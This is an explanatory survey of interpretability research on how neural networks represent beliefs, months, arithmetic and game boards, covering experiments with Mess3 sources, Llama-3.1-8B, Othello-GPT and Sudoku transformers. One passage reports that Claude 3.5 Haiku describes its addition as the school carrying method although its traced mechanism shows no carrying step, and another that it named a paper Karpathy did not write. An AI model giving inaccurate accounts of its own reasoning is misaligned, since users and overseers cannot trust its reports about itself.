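Many sources have parts, and a network could represent its beliefs about them together or separately. For example, an observer might receive pairs of symbols from two independent copies of the two-state source. A joint representation gives the probability of each combination, AA, AB, BA and BB, which takes three numbers because the four probabilities sum to 1. A factored representation gives the probability of A for each copy, which takes two numbers. It loses no information, because the copies are independent and the joint probabilities can be found by multiplication. If the probabilities of A are 0.74 and 0.26, the probability of AA is their product, 0.19.

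The saving grows quickly with the number of parts. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined three Mess3 sources with two Bloch Walks. At each step, every Mess3 source emits one of three symbols and every Bloch Walk one of four, so there are $3^3 \times 4^2 = 432$ possible combinations. They gave each combination its own token and added a start marker, for 433 tokens in total. The network received only the tokens, with nothing to indicate that each combination stood for five symbols.

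Each source needs three numbers, two of which can vary freely. A joint representation of the five sources therefore varies in $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, while a factored one varies in $5 \times 2 = 10$. Both allow equally good predictions, so the network's outputs alone could not show which one it uses.

The researchers counted how many dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's activity. The joint form would need 135, fewer than its total because many of its dimensions hardly vary, and the factored form would need 10. The network needed about 100 before training and 11 after. It had only 120 dimensions, too few for the whole joint form, but networks with up to 480 gave similar results.

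A low dimension count does not prove that each source has its own dimensions. To check this, the researchers varied one source's symbols, kept the other four fixed, and measured how many dimensions the activity used. The five counts added up to 14, while all the variation together used 12, so the sources' dimensions overlapped only slightly. Networks also learned a factored form when each source depended on the symbols of those before it in a chain. The beliefs can still be kept separate because the tokens reveal the symbols through which the sources affect one another.

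The way a transformer produces probabilities may explain part of this result. Its logits are logarithms of probabilities, up to a constant. If the sources are independent, a token's probability is a product of five probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms. Such logits vary in at most 12 dimensions, two for each Mess3 source and three for each Bloch Walk. Accurate prediction therefore favors something like the factored form by the last layer, where the researchers measured the dimensions. This explanation applies less well before the first layer, yet the embeddings also had about 12 substantial dimensions and separated the symbols of the five sources.

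### When the factored form predicts worse

Shai and colleagues next changed the data so that a factored representation would lose information. With some probability, they replaced a token with a random one.

Suppose, for example, that the two copies of the two-state source each have even odds of being in A or B, and that half of all tokens are random pairs. After the observer sees the pair 11, the exact probabilities are 0.445 for AA, 0.205 for AB, 0.205 for BA and 0.145 for BB. Each copy has a probability of 0.65 of being in A, but the two are no longer independent. The second copy is in A with probability 0.68 if the first is in A, but only 0.59 if the first is in B. A copy in A is more likely to produce a 1, so if the first copy is in A, the token is more likely to be genuine, and the second 1 is then better evidence that the second copy is also in A. Two separate probabilities of 0.65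 can't express this dependence.

The researchers trained networks at eight noise levels between 0 and 50%. At every level, the activity shrank to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps. It stayed near 10 when there was little noise, but with more noise it later spread into additional dimensions as the network's predictions continued to improve.

Someone who considered only the data and the objective would expect the joint form, because it allows a lower prediction error than the factored form at any noise level above zero. The architecture or the training method, in other words inductive bias, must therefore have led the networks to the factored form first. In linear networks, too, the training data determine the hidden layer only when combined with a further assumption about the weights. The factored stage also matters in practice, because developers usually stop training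 before a network reaches the lowest possible error.

It is less clear what kind of bias this is. Shai and colleagues describe it as a bias towards factoring, but gradient descent may simply learn first whatever reduces the error most, and separate beliefs already capture most of what can be predicted. In the example, multiplying them gives AA a probability of 0.4225, close to the exact 0.445. The remaining 5% of the variance could also contain some information about the connections between sources.

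The number of dimensions also depends on the architecture. Simple recurrent networks with 32 units needed about 10 dimensions to explain 95% of the variance, while those with 64 units needed about 16. Both numbers are far below the joint prediction, but the larger network fits the factored prediction less well.

### How attention changes the update

Finding beliefs in a network's activity does not show how the network computes them. The 2024 experiments did not test whether the transformer performed anything like Bayesian updating. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) investigated this in single-layer transformers.

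The exact update is sequential, but an attention layer adds up contributions from earlier symbols all at once. Piotrowski and colleagues therefore proposed a restricted update. It starts from the belief $\pi$ that an observer holds before seeing any symbols, and adds a separate correction for each symbol $z_s$ up to the current position $d$:

$\pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \left[ \Pr(S_d \mid z_s) - \pi \right]$

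Here $\Pr(S_d \mid z_s)$ is the belief about the current state given only the symbol $z_s$. In the two-state example, a 1 adds 0.3 to the belief in A if it is the latest symbol. This correction is multiplied by 0.8 for each step further back, so it is 0.24 for a 1 one step earlier and 0.192 for a 1 two steps earlier.

| Two symbols, in order | Exact belief that the source was in A at the second | Restricted update |
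|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.92 | 1.04 |
| 1, 0 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 0, 1 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 0, 0 | 0.08 | −0.04 |

The restricted update ranks the four cases correctly, but two of its values are not valid probabilities. A later part of the network would have to convert them into valid ones.

This is roughly what Piotrowski and colleagues found in transformers trained on Mess3. After the attention layer, the activity formed a fractal that closely resembled the one from the restricted update and differed from the belief shape. After the feed-forward layer, the activity matched the exact beliefs. Attention to earlier symbols also faded at the expected rate. If $x$ is the probability of moving to each of the other two states, the corrections are multiplied by $1 - 3x$ at each step, which is 0.55 for $x = 0.15$.

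When $x$ is above 1/3, this factor is negative. At $x = 0.5$, for instance, the source never stays in the same state, so evidence for a state at one step is evidence against it at the next. The corrections must then alternate in sign, but attention weights can't be negative. A network with one attention head formed an incomplete belief shape and predicted worse. A network with two heads, whose contributions pointed in opposite directions, produced the alternating pattern and the right shape.

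These results connect the source to an algorithm as well as a representation, but deriving the first fractal also requires knowing how attention works. The researchers noticed the fading attention in trained networks before they derived its exact form, so this was not purely a prediction. The embeddings at the first two positions point opposite to the predicted direction, for reasons the researchers do not yet understand, and their theory does not explain how the feed-forward layer transforms one fractal into the other.

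### Larger models and unknown sources

Most of this research comes from the research organisation Simplex and its collaborators, and most of it concerns small networks. The sources in the 2024 experiments had three to five states and two or three symbols. For natural language, or even a board game, a full belief would have more dimensions than a network's residual stream, so a network could hold it only in compressed form. Computing the exact beliefs for comparison would also take too much work.

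In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the sources small but used ordinary language models. They gave six language models, the largest with about nine billion parameters, sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. They designed 30 of these sources for the study, so the language models are unlikely to have seen them in training. After enough letters, linear regression recovered the beliefs from the language models' activity, with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the source and language model.

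Balcells and colleagues also replaced the activity at the last ten positions with the pattern for a different belief. The models' predictions generally moved towards those that the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect. But a belief also determines the next-letter probabilities, so the intervention may have worked through those alone. The researchers could also change the rest of the belief, but it is still unclear whether that affects later predictions.

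Their controls show why a high regression score needs careful interpretation. They also gave the models letters from simplified sources, in which each letter depended on at most the one before it, and tested how well the resulting activity predicted the beliefs that an observer of the original source would form from the same recent letters. The scores were still surprisingly high for examples from three of the four families of sources. Like other probes, the regression may extract a belief that the model never computes. However, letters from the original source gave higher scores in most cases, and the size of the difference tended to vary as the theory predicted.

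The method becomes much weaker when nobody knows the source. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched one layer of Google's language model Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose combined activity might form a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. Levinson had no predicted shape to compare them with, so the search had to start from the model's internals. It produced 13 candidates, and in five of them, position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did on at least one of two sets of samples.

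Only one of these five also had a positive result when Levinson changed the activity to steer the model's text. Its corners seemed to stand for the first, second and third person. Its steering score was 0.42, but groups of randomly chosen features scored up to 0.36. Levinson describes the evidence as preliminary.

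## Months and sums in language models

Nobody can write down the process that generates ordinary text, but researchers can count how often words occur near each other, and for some words these counts predict a good deal about a model's internal activity. The months of the year are a good test case because researchers have also studied how a language model calculates with them.

### From word counts to a circle

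Several groups had noticed that language models represent the months as points on a circle, in calendar order. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explained this with a table of word counts called a co-occurrence matrix. It has a row and a column for every word in the vocabulary, and the entry for words $i$ and $j$ is

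$M_{ij} = \dfrac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\frac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$

Here $P_{ij}$ measures how often words $i$ and $j$ appear within 16 words of each other, with closer pairs counting for more, and $P_i$ measures how often word $i$ appears. The entry is 0 if the words occur together as often as expected by chance, 1 if they do so three times as often, and −1 if they do so a third as often.

Word embedding models, such as word2vec, learn from these counts alone. They give each word a vector, a list of numbers. Earlier work had shown that training such a model roughly amounts to choosing vectors so that multiplying those of any two words $i$ and $j$ entry by entry and adding up the results gives a number close to $M_{ij}$. If the vectors have fewer entries than the vocabulary has words, the model keeps only the strongest patterns in the matrix.

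Karkada and colleagues assume that the entry for two months depends only on the interval between them. January and March then have the same entry as June and August, and December is as close to January as January is to February. Number the months from 0 to 11 and let $C(d)$ be the entry for months $d$ apart. If you multiply the months' part of the matrix by a wave that completes $k$ cycles a year, you get the same wave back, only larger or smaller:

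$\sum_j C(i-j)\cos(\pi kj/6) = \lambda_k\cos(\pi ki/6), \quad \lambda_k = \sum_d C(d)\cos(\pi kd/6)$

Multiplying the matrix by a cosine wave only rescales the wave, by its strength $\lambda_k$, because months equally far before and after month $i$ have equal entries in row $i$ and the shifts they cause cancel. The sine wave with the same $k$ has the same strength. The matrix is therefore a sum of such waves, and the vector for month $i$ has entries proportional to $\sqrt{\lambda_k}\cos(\pi ki/6)$ and $\sqrt{\lambda_k}\sin(\pi ki/6)$.

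For $k = 1$, these two entries are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and each month is 30 degrees further around than the last. Suppose $C(d)$ starts at 1 and halves with each extra month of separation. The strengths are 1.98 for the yearly wave, 0.98 for the twice-yearly wave and 0.61 for the next. Because the yearly wave is the strongest, a plot of the two directions in which the months vary most shows a circle. The weaker waves bend the circle into additional directions.

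The counts don't determine the vectors without a further assumption. A model like word2vec trains two vectors for each word, one for the word itself and one for its role as a neighbour of other words, and only products between the two sets have to match the matrix. One set can therefore change if the other compensates, as in a linear network. Karkada and colleagues remove this freedom by assuming that the two sets start out as rotated copies of each other, because gradient descent then keeps them balanced. They acknowledge that the real matrix violates one of their simplifying assumptions, so they usually get the overall size of the waves wrong, though the relative sizes and the frequencies appear to be right.

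### Months and years in real models

To test the theory, Karkada and colleagues counted words in 3.37 million Wikipedia articles and found that the months' entries depend mainly on the interval. They estimated how quickly the entries fall as the interval grows and calculated the shape the months should form. This shape agreed well with word embeddings trained on the same articles and with the internal activity of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.

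The researchers already knew about the circle, so their derivation explains it rather than predicts it. But the theory also has consequences that nobody had checked. Years are like months except that they don't wrap around, so the theory gives an open curve. Plotting the embeddings of the years along any two of their main directions should produce the kind of looping curve that two sine waves trace out together. The Wikipedia embeddings followed these curves, with kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about the wars that those years relate to their neighbours differently from other years.

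Some departures from the theory have nothing to do with meaning. Gemma reads numbers one digit at a time, so its activity is unusually similar for 1735, 1835 and 1935. The word "May" doesn't fit the circle of word embeddings well because it is also a verb, so the researchers left it out when they calculated the main directions. In Gemma, a prompt that makes the meaning clear solves this problem, and the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer. The theory doesn't cover this use of context.

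### Removing the months' links to each other

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle comes from sentences that mention two months. They set all 144 entries between months in the matrix to zero, as if months appeared together no more often than chance would predict. The paper describes this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but the researchers changed the matrix without removing any text.

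In the theory, vectors with one entry for each word in the vocabulary would reproduce these zeros. But with 1,000 entries for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and the products of their vectors came close to the values that the researchers had deleted.

The information survived in the months' links to other words. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" appears more often near "August". Thousands of words vary with the season, at least slightly, so the yearly cycle appears in a large part of the matrix and 144 entries hardly affect it. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

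Someone trying to predict a model's representation of the months by searching its training data only for sentences about their order could find none and wrongly conclude that the model had no way to learn it. Deleting such sentences might also fail to keep a model from learning the order, at least in word embeddings.

### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested whether Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, finds the month six months after August by going halfway round a circle of months. This is the obvious method given such a circle, and small networks trained on modular addition also use circles. They asked the model about months, weekdays and hours, with intervals of up to two full cycles, and compared these with plain sums of numbers up to 100.

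If you number the months from January and add the interval to the starting month's number, the model's accuracy depends heavily on the size of the sum. This pattern in its answers is a clue to its mechanism. The table gives the corresponding figures for weekdays, numbered from Monday, and for hours.

| Size of the sum | Months | Weekdays | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to one cycle | 100% | 95.2% | 100% |
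| Between one and two cycles | 68.1% | 87.8% | 81.1% |
| Between two and three cycles | 30.8% | 25.0% | 17.8% |

Larger sums tend to come with longer intervals, which might be harder for some other reason. But even when the interval was at most one cycle, most errors occurred where the answer had to pass the end of the cycle. A circle has no end, so a model that only rotated it should make no more errors on "two months after December" than on "two months after March". The errors are therefore evidence against pure rotation. They don't establish what the model does instead, since a model that ran through a memorised list of months could make the same errors after December.

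Feucht and colleagues used interchange interventions. They trained a search procedure to find a few directions in the model's activity that carry the starting month. If the search succeeds, copying the activity along those directions from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December, which is two months after October. They repeated the search and the test for the interval and for the answer.

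Researchers could replace the starting month or the interval in the model's internal state at the last word of the prompt with more than 95% success just before the feed-forward part of layer 18. Immediately after that part, the success rate for replacing the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while the rate for replacing the answer reached 100%. The model therefore seems to combine the two inputs in that feed-forward part. The results for weekdays, hours and plain sums were similar.

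Under the rotation account, the circle should be at the last word, where the model combines month and interval. Feucht and colleagues could recover the circle in every layer at the word "August", but at the last word they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

### Fourteen becomes February

To find the month six months after August, the eighth month, a model that used ordinary addition would compute 6 + 8 = 14 and then convert 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues tested this by copying the model's internal activity for the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, and the model tended to answer "February". For months, this worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without intervention. For weekdays and hours, the intervention at layer 18 also produced the expected answer in at least 40% of cases.

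Copying activity in the other direction, from questions about months into plain sums, gave more specific evidence. Activity from "six months after August" made the model output 14. Across all the questions about months, the model gave the expected number more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. It never answered with a month. It also gave different numbers for sums such as 3 and 15, which both correspond to March. Rotation around a circle of twelve months would have lost that difference.

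On questions the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the copied activity still produced the correct sum, 30 in this case, 63% of the time. The model had often added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month, which the wrong answer alone wouldn't have shown.

Feucht and colleagues trained probes on plain addition to see how the model stores such sums, and found waves in its activity with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. These periods suit a decimal number system, and none matches the 12 months, 7 weekdays or 24 hours. The same waves appeared in the questions about months, weekdays and hours, and the researchers could alter the answers in the expected way by changing them. For example, "four months after March" gives a sum of 7, and setting the waves to the values for 6 should turn July into June. However, they had to make the waves ten times stronger than normal,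 which suggests that other activity also carries information about the answer.

Finally, the researchers identified 28 neurons, or units, in the feed-forward part of layer 18 that write to the directions for the sum. They make up about 0.2% of the neurons there. These 28 include all the neurons identified for months and weekdays, and all but one of those for hours. Accuracy on plain sums fell from 95% to 24% when the researchers switched off the 28 neurons, but only to 86% when they switched off all the others in that part of the layer.

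The 28 neurons form groups, one for each period. For "four hours after 18:00", the neurons with period 5 push the activity in several directions that add up to the direction for 22. That direction would be the same for 2, 7 or 12, which also leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, and the other groups narrow the answer down. Two neurons respond to whether the sum is odd or even. Without these two neurons, the model gives more probability to the numbers next to the right answer.

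The counts of month pairs correctly predict the circle, but anyone who took the circle for the algorithm would be wrong about Llama-3.1-8B. Knowing more about those counts wouldn't have helped. The model adds months with a mechanism that also works on plain numbers, so predicting its use for months would require considering what else the model had learned and whether training would reuse it. The circle may still have some role, because Feucht and colleagues didn't work out how the model turns 14 into February. They also examined only one model and only questions that go forward in time.

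### Trigonometry or a bag of heuristics

Two earlier papers disagree about how language models do the addition itself. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the activity for a number $a$ is close to a weighted combination of nine quantities: $a$ itself, and

$\cos(2\pi a/T), \ \sin(2\pi a/T) \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$

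A point that goes round a circle while moving along a line traces a helix, like a spiral staircase, which is why this is called a generalised helix.

They tested the helix formula by giving GPT-J a sum with a wrong first number and replacing that number's activity with the helix for the right one. This raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's real activity for the right number. A polynomial in $a$ with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the helix doesn't work merely because it is flexible enough to fit anything.

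According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, the models add with a version of the Clock algorithm, which other researchers had proposed for modular addition. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix for $a+b$, and later layers convert that helix into an answer.

There is good evidence that GPT-J constructs a helix for the sum, but weaker evidence that it uses the Clock to do so. The Pizza algorithm also produces the angle for $a+b$, and Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the step that distinguishes the Clock, which is multiplying waves for $a$ by waves for $b$. They add that a model might use the Clock together with other methods. The helix for the sum also influenced Llama-3.1-8B's answers less than it influenced those of the other two models.

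In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two Llama 3 models, and reached a very different conclusion. They argue that these models use a "bag of heuristics", a collection of simple rules, rather than a general algorithm or a memorised table of sums. For 226 − 68, for instance, one neuron in Llama3-8B is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of all the answers in that range. Other neurons respond to different patterns in the numbers. Each neuron favours many answers, and the right answer, 158, gets the most support overall.

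About 200 neurons per layer, 1.5% of the total, were enough for Llama3-8B to do arithmetic well. For each operation, Nikankin and colleagues compared the most important neurons with a list of patterns, or heuristics, they had identified by eye, such as "the result lies in this range". They counted a neuron as a match if the sums that activated it most overlapped enough with those that fit the pattern. By this standard, 91% of the neurons implemented at least one heuristic.

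The two accounts agree on more than their titles suggest. A neuron that is active whenever the sum ends in 4 follows a simple rule, and its activity is also a wave with a period of 10. Nikankin and colleagues would call it a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would say it reads from the helix. Nikankin and colleagues accept that waves are part of the mechanism but think the full mechanism is more complex.

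The main difference between the two accounts is whether the neurons work together. Nikankin and colleagues describe the heuristics as unrelated, and say that their unordered combination explains most of the accuracy. If the Clock account is right, the neurons should be coordinated to produce the correct angle on each circle. Feucht and colleagues' results support coordination, at least in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The neurons they identified are few and have recognisable patterns, as one would expect from a set of heuristics, but those with the same period combine to point to the correct remainder.

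That doesn't settle the question for arithmetic in general. Nikankin and colleagues studied all four basic operations and found that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation mattered only for that operation. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that the helix worked less well outside addition and subtraction. For division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, it preserved less of the relevant activity than a standard statistical summary of the same size. A model could use a coordinated method for sums and a less coordinated one for division.

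### How Claude 3.5 Haiku explains its sums

An observer who can't look inside a model can still ask it how it got an answer. Researchers tried this in 2025 with Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, after tracing how it adds 36 and 59. To trace the addition, they broke the model's activity down into features, each active for a recognisable kind of input, and followed how some features influenced others.

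The model computed the sum along parallel paths. One path led from features for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60" to a feature for a sum near 92. Another led from features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together these give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. This result could support either the heuristics account, because the paths follow separate rules, or the helix account, because the last digit has a period of 10.

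The researchers then asked the model for the sum and, after it answered, asked it to explain briefly how it got there. It described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. The researchers traced the answer again for this conversation and found the same paths as before.

The explanation is partly right, because one path does combine the 6 and the 9. But the researchers found no step that carries the 1, and the explanation leaves out the estimate of the sum's rough size. Such tracing captures only part of what a model does, so it could have missed a carrying step, though the paths it did find would be enough to get the answer without one.

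Wrong answers wouldn't easily show that the explanation is false either. If the model's rough estimate were too low, it might answer 85, the same answer a child would give after forgetting to carry the 1.

The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating the explanations in its training text, which describe the school method, and learned to add separately, because training kept whatever improved its predictions. If so, someone who knew the training data could have predicted the explanation quite easily, but would have learned little about the mechanism from it.

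The model also used this mechanism when nobody had asked it for a sum. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year of publication. Volume 36 came out in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding a 9 and a 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. Llama-3.1-8B also uses the same neurons for plain sums and questions about dates.

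### When a model reports that it doesn't know

In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue that it is hazardous to infer a language model's abilities from how well it explains things, because its outputs come from many parallel mechanisms of uneven quality. They think such explanations are tempting to trust because of how we judge people. We reasonably expect someone who can explain something well to be good at related tasks, and we take a failure to explain as a sign that they don't understand. Queloz and Beckmann grant that human brains also do many things at once, but think that people's abilities go together reliably enough for the inference to work in practice.

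They also warn against the opposite mistake of concluding from a poor answer that a model lacks a sound procedure, since other mechanisms can override it. Llama-3.1-8B's errors about months are a related case, because the model often reached the right sum but then named the wrong month.

Some of a model's statements about itself do depend on a relevant internal state. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented name, it replied that it couldn't find a record of him. Researchers found a group of features that are active by default when a user asks a question and that lead the model to decline it. Features for familiar people and known answers suppress this group.

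Interventions supported this account. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport. When they weakened them in the question about Jordan, its answer sometimes expressed uncertainty. The admission of ignorance therefore had an internal cause related to what it reported, whereas the researchers found no such link for the model's claim to have carried the 1.

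The link is loose, however. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and strengthening the features for unfamiliar names wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The model can also answer when it lacks the relevant information. Asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he didn't write. Some of the features for familiar people and known answers were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It had apparently recognised Karpathy's name without being able to recall one of his papers, so the fact that it answered was better evidence that the name was familiar than that it had information about his papers.

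## Game boards and maps learned from sequences

Researchers have used lists of board game moves to test the claim that a system trained only to predict symbols can learn only surface statistics, meaning correlations among the symbols that don't reflect the process behind them. These lists suit this test because they name squares in order without describing the board or the rules. Language models are harder to use as evidence about what prediction alone can teach, because their training text already explains most of what researchers test them on.

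### The surface-statistics claim

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) cites Emily Bender and Alexander Koller for the philosophical version of this claim. In 2020 they argued that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. In its strongest form, the argument is that meaning connects symbols to something outside them, but the training data contain only the symbols, so the system gets no evidence of the connection however much text it is trained on. Training also doesn't seem to require the connection, since correlations among symbols are enough to lower the error.

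The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner reply that a system described in low-level terms can still have higher-level structure. Merge sort can be described as copying numbers between memory locations, but it also merges sorted halves. Similarly, a network described as predicting the next symbol from correlations might do so by keeping track of a board. They are right, but their argument gives no reason to think that any particular network has such structure.

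Both sides could be right, because Bender and Koller's conclusion is about meaning, and a network could contain a perfect record of a board without its symbols referring to any real discs. The experiments with games and maps test the narrower claim that networks contain no such record.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Four discs start in the centre, which leaves 60 squares to play.

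Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. Each square was represented by an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that C4 is next to B4. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time on new games, compared with 93.29% before training.

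There are far too many possible games to memorise, but the researchers still tested for memorisation. They trained another network on 20 million games, none of which began with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate on games it had never seen was still only 0.02%.

They then trained a probe with one hidden layer to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the network's activity. In the best layer, the probe misclassified 1.7% of the squares. The same kind of probe misclassified more than 25% when they applied it to a network with random weights, so the probe was not simply computing the board from the moves.

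To test whether the network uses this record, the researchers picked a position and a square, then adjusted the network's activity until the probe's output showed a different disc there. If the network relies on the record, it should then predict the moves that are legal on the altered board. The researchers took as many of its top predictions as that board had legal moves, then counted the illegal moves included and the legal ones left out. These errors averaged 0.12 per position, compared with 2.68 for the predictions made before the adjustment.

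The intervention worked equally well on boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59. This is strong evidence against a stored list of continuations, because such a list would have no entries for those boards.

### Mine and yours

Simpler, linear probes had been wrong about more than 20% of squares, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in a non-linear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, examined the same network and found that the linear probes had done poorly because they were trained to distinguish black discs from white ones. Linear probes trained to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for black and white. Always guessing the most common state of each square at each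 point in the game gave 61.8%.

The choice matters so much because a linear probe can add two stored values but cannot multiply them. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let $s$ be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disc is black when $m \times s = 1$ and white when the product is −1. A linear probe therefore cannot recover the colour from a network that stores $m$ and $s$ separately, but a probe with a hidden layer can.

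With hindsight, the training data favour this code. The move lists do not record colour, and whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player making it. But people who knew both the data and the rules still looked for colours first.

The new code also made interventions simpler. Adding a single vector in each layer was enough to change a disc's owner, and the network's predictions then averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. For erasing a disc, the averages were 0.02 and 2.73.

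The record of the board is only part of the mechanism. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer in which their probes read all 64 squares correctly with the first layer from which they could read all the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves were sometimes readable in an earlier layer than the full board, and this became more common towards the end. Altering the network's record of the board still changed its predictions in late positions, so the network seems to have more than one way to find a legal move. Late in the game most empty squares are likely to be legal, so a cruder rule may be enough. A network can therefore contain both surface statistics and a record of the board.

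The result seems to hold for more than one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learn the layout of the board, with very similar features.

### Rows, columns and boxes

A Sudoku player fills a nine-by-nine grid so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained a transformer on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million puzzles, and it solved 97.5% of new ones. Their linear probes identified the digit in each cell correctly at most 80% of the time, although the work on Othello had led them to expect that the model would record it.

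A different set of probes detected whether a given digit already appears in a given row, column or box, and in the middle layers they were right every time. A solver needs this information because a digit can go in an empty cell only if it is absent from that cell's row, column and box.

The geometry of the network's activity supports this account. Suppose the direction for "7 can go in this cell" is the sum of three equal-length directions, one for each of the cell's units, and that directions for different units are at right angles. The directions for two cells should then have a cosine similarity of 1/3 if the cells share one unit, and 2/3 if they share two, such as a row and a box. Kniazev and Fijalkow measured about 0.33 and 0.65, and close to zero for cells that share no unit.

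Someone could have predicted this code by asking which differences between grids affect the solution. Suppose column 1 has a 4 in row 1 and a 7 in row 2, while column 5 has a 7 in row 1 and a 4 in row 2. Swapping the 4s and 7s in these four cells leaves every row, column and box with the same digits, so the remaining cells have the same solution. Recording every cell would therefore preserve a difference that isn't needed to solve the puzzle.

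The weak result for cells shows only that the digits are not available in the simplest format. The network may still encode them in another form. Linear probes for colour in Othello did about as badly, although the network did encode the colours differently.

Kniazev and Fijalkow confirmed by intervention that the network uses the units. They took puzzles in which the network was about to place a digit and changed its activity to indicate that the digit was already in the row, column and box. Doing this at layer 4 changed the top prediction in over 99% of cases, and in 73% the new prediction was a valid placement on the original grid.

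They also found 91 neurons in the last layer that each respond when one particular cell has only one possible digit left. In puzzles with two such cells, they disabled the neurons for the cell the network was about to fill. The probability of that placement fell by 0.59 on average, while the score of the other placement rose slightly.

### Walks on a grid

The Sudoku network kept information that its task requires, but *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes networks that keep more than they need to predict the next step. The researchers trained small transformers on random walks over a square grid. Each symbol is a move up, down, left or right, and the walker must reach a set endpoint after exactly 20 moves. The networks saw at most eight moves of each walk.

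The first attention layer computes the walker's average movement. If the moves are right, right, up and left, the walker is at (1, 1) and the average is (0.25, 0.25). The layer also records the number of moves, and the average and this number together determine the position. The layer loses the order of the moves, but the order doesn't affect the rest of the walk.

In one version, obstacles force the walker to move up or down from (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 0), with the same probabilities at all three positions. The activity after attention still distinguishes the positions, like that of the transformer that Shai and colleagues trained on sequences of random bits. Networks trained with different endpoints and obstacles also had very similar activity at this stage and differed only at later stages. The researchers suggest that transformers keep the position because attention can compute it so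 easily.

Sixty recurrent networks trained on the same walks reached the same, lowest possible prediction error. Probes could read the position from these networks too, but position accounted for much less of their activity, and they had no separate stage devoted to it. The data and the objective therefore don't determine how a network organizes its information about the grid, even when its predictions are optimal.

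### Family trees without a tree

When a prompt describes new people or places, a large language model has to build any map of them as it reads. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) gave 11 models short descriptions such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol" and asked about relationships the text didn't state. Models with more than about ten billion parameters usually answered correctly, even when the names were invented.

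The researchers then replaced the model's internal activity for "Beth" in the prompt about Alice with its activity for "Eve" from a prompt in which Daisy has a daughter Eve. The model treated Eve as Alice's daughter and Carol's mother, which had been Beth's place in the family. If the activity for "Eve" had contained the fact "has mother Daisy", the model would have named Daisy as Eve's mother. The models therefore represent names and places in the family separately.

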